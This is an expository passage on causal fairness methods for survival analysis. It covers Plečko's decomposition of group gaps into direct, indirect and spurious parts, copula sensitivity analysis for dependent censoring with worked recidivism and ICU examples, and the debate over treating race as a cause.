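Plečko (2026), in *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis*, estimates how much of a gap between groups comes from each pathway at each time. The direct part is the effect of race that the other variables do not explain. The indirect part is the effect of race through mediators, which are variables race may affect, such as employment. The part Plečko calls spurious comes from variables such as age, which differ between the groups but are not effects of race.

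The calculation changes one factor at a time. Suppose that within two years, police rearrest 20% of older white people who have jobs. The rate is 15 percentage points higher for young people, 10 points higher for people without jobs, and 3 points higher for Black people than for white people of the same age and job status. In the white group, 40% are young and 30% have no job, while in the Black group, 50% are young and 50% have no job.

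| | Rearrested within two years | Change |
|---|---|---|
| White group | 29.0% | |
| Same ages and jobs, with the rates for Black people | 32.0% | +3.0 (direct) |
| The Black group's employment as well | 34.0% | +2.0 (indirect) |
| The Black group's ages as well | 35.5% | +1.5 (spurious) |

For survival curves, each row averages the predicted share not yet rearrested by time t:

Σ S(t | race a, w, z) × P(w | race b, z) × P(z | race c)

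The sum runs over all values of the mediators w and the background variables z. Changing a, b and c from white to Black one at a time gives the three parts, and repeating this for each t shows how the parts change over time. If a job lowered rearrest more for one group than for the other, the sizes of the parts would depend on the order in which a, b and c were changed.

Plečko applied the method to 249,958 admissions to Australian intensive care units, including 10,436 admissions of Indigenous patients. Non-Indigenous patients had a survival advantage that grew during the first three weeks and then shrank. After 80 days, the confidence intervals for the gap included zero. Someone looking only at the later curves might conclude that the groups fared equally.

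Indigenous patients arrived with more chronic and acute illness, which lowered their survival by almost three percentage points after 50 days and by more later. They were also younger on average, which raised their survival, and the direct part raised it too. These effects were large, given that fewer than 10% of all patients died, but they nearly canceled out. Equal rearrest curves could likewise hide a disadvantage in employment or policing if the group facing it were older.

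The direct part includes every difference that the recorded variables miss, so it is easy to misread as discrimination. In this example it favors Indigenous patients, which hardly shows that hospitals were biased in their favor. It could also reflect differences in who reaches intensive care at all. In recidivism data, it would include unequal policing along with unrecorded differences in risk.

The "spurious" part can also include harm. Plečko groups the socioeconomic status of a patient's postcode with age, so any harm from living in a poor area counts as spurious. Treating the postcode as a mediator would move that harm into the indirect part. Researchers studying rearrest would face the same choice about neighborhoods and prior arrests, and their choice could make the reported effect of race larger or smaller.

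All three estimates also assume that no unmeasured factor affects two of the variables. Plečko names geographic remoteness as a possible violation, because it may be related to Indigenous status, illness on arrival and later survival. Living in a heavily policed area could make it harder for people leaving jail to find a job and also raise their chance of arrest. The analysis would then attribute some of the effect of policing to employment.

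### Allowing for dependent censoring

Plečko's method can also handle censoring that is related to the event. In a second analysis, the event was readmission to intensive care, and some patients died before they could be readmitted. Frail patients are more likely both to die and to need readmission, so treating deaths as ordinary censoring would be wrong. Plečko assumes a degree of dependence between time to death and time to readmission, then repeats the analysis with other degrees of dependence.

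A copula links the two times by combining their separate survival functions into a joint one. Kendall's tau measures the strength of this link. For two randomly chosen people, tau is the chance that one would have both events earlier than the other, minus the chance that each would have one event earlier. Tau is 0 if the times are independent. At 0.5, one person would have both events earlier in 75% of pairs.

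The earlier example of revocations shows how much this can matter. Both groups had a rearrest hazard of 0.30 a year while free, but their revocation hazards were 0.10 and 0.30. With one common type of copula, the Clayton, the estimated shares whom police would rearrest within two years if revocations stopped are:

| Kendall's tau | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 46% | 47% |
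| 0.5 | 50% | 59% |
| 0.8 | 53% | 67% |

The records are identical in every row, but the estimated gap is zero if the analyst assumes independence and 14 points if the analyst assumes strong dependence. Tau may also differ between the groups. If it were 0.5 in the first group and 0 in the second, the first group's rate would be 50% and the second's 45%. The North Carolina results make a difference in tau plausible, because violations there predicted arrest less accurately for Black probationers.

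Plečko tried values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8. Indigenous patients had a greater need for readmission overall, partly because they were sicker on arrival, although their younger age reduced the difference. The direct effect was too uncertain to support a conclusion. A recidivism study could report its racial gap across the same range of values. In Broward County the gap would probably change little, because returns to custody did not detectably differ by race.

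### Whether race can be a cause

Both causal models involve comparing a person's outcome with what would happen if their race were different and other things stayed the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, and separately Kasirzadeh and Smart, doubt that this comparison makes sense. They argue that treating race as a cause that could be changed on its own overlooks the social meaning that makes race what it is. On this view, segregated neighborhoods and frequent police contact are part of what it means to be Black in the United States, so someone who changed race but kept a white person's address, schooling and history with the police would not be a realistic comparison.

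This objection is a serious problem for splitting the effect of race into pathways. If unequal housing is part of what race is, a model that holds housing constant removes part of what it is meant to measure, and the "direct effect" that remains describes very few real people.

Researchers can't change a person's race, so the usual response is to study perceived race, an approach that Han and colleagues take from Greiner and Rubin. A researcher can change what an official believes about a person's race, for example by giving two parole boards the same file with different names. Whether the boards' decisions depend on that belief is a question with a clear answer, and it bears directly on discrimination. Sen and Wasow suggest another approach, describing race as a "bundle of sticks", a set of elements that researchers may be able to study separately.

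Studying the effect of perceived race works best for a single decision, such as a parole hearing. Time to rearrest depends on the perceptions of many people over months or years, including police officers, landlords and employers. Changing only what the jail's screening staff perceive is a different intervention from changing what everyone perceives for the next two years. Han and colleagues' thought experiment involves two people who are identical except for how others perceive their race, but it does not specify whose perceptions would change or when.

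Much of the evidence on bias does not depend on settling this dispute. Researchers can measure a gap between survival curves without treating race as a cause. They can also test how shortening supervision or offering housing affects the gap, because a government can change both.
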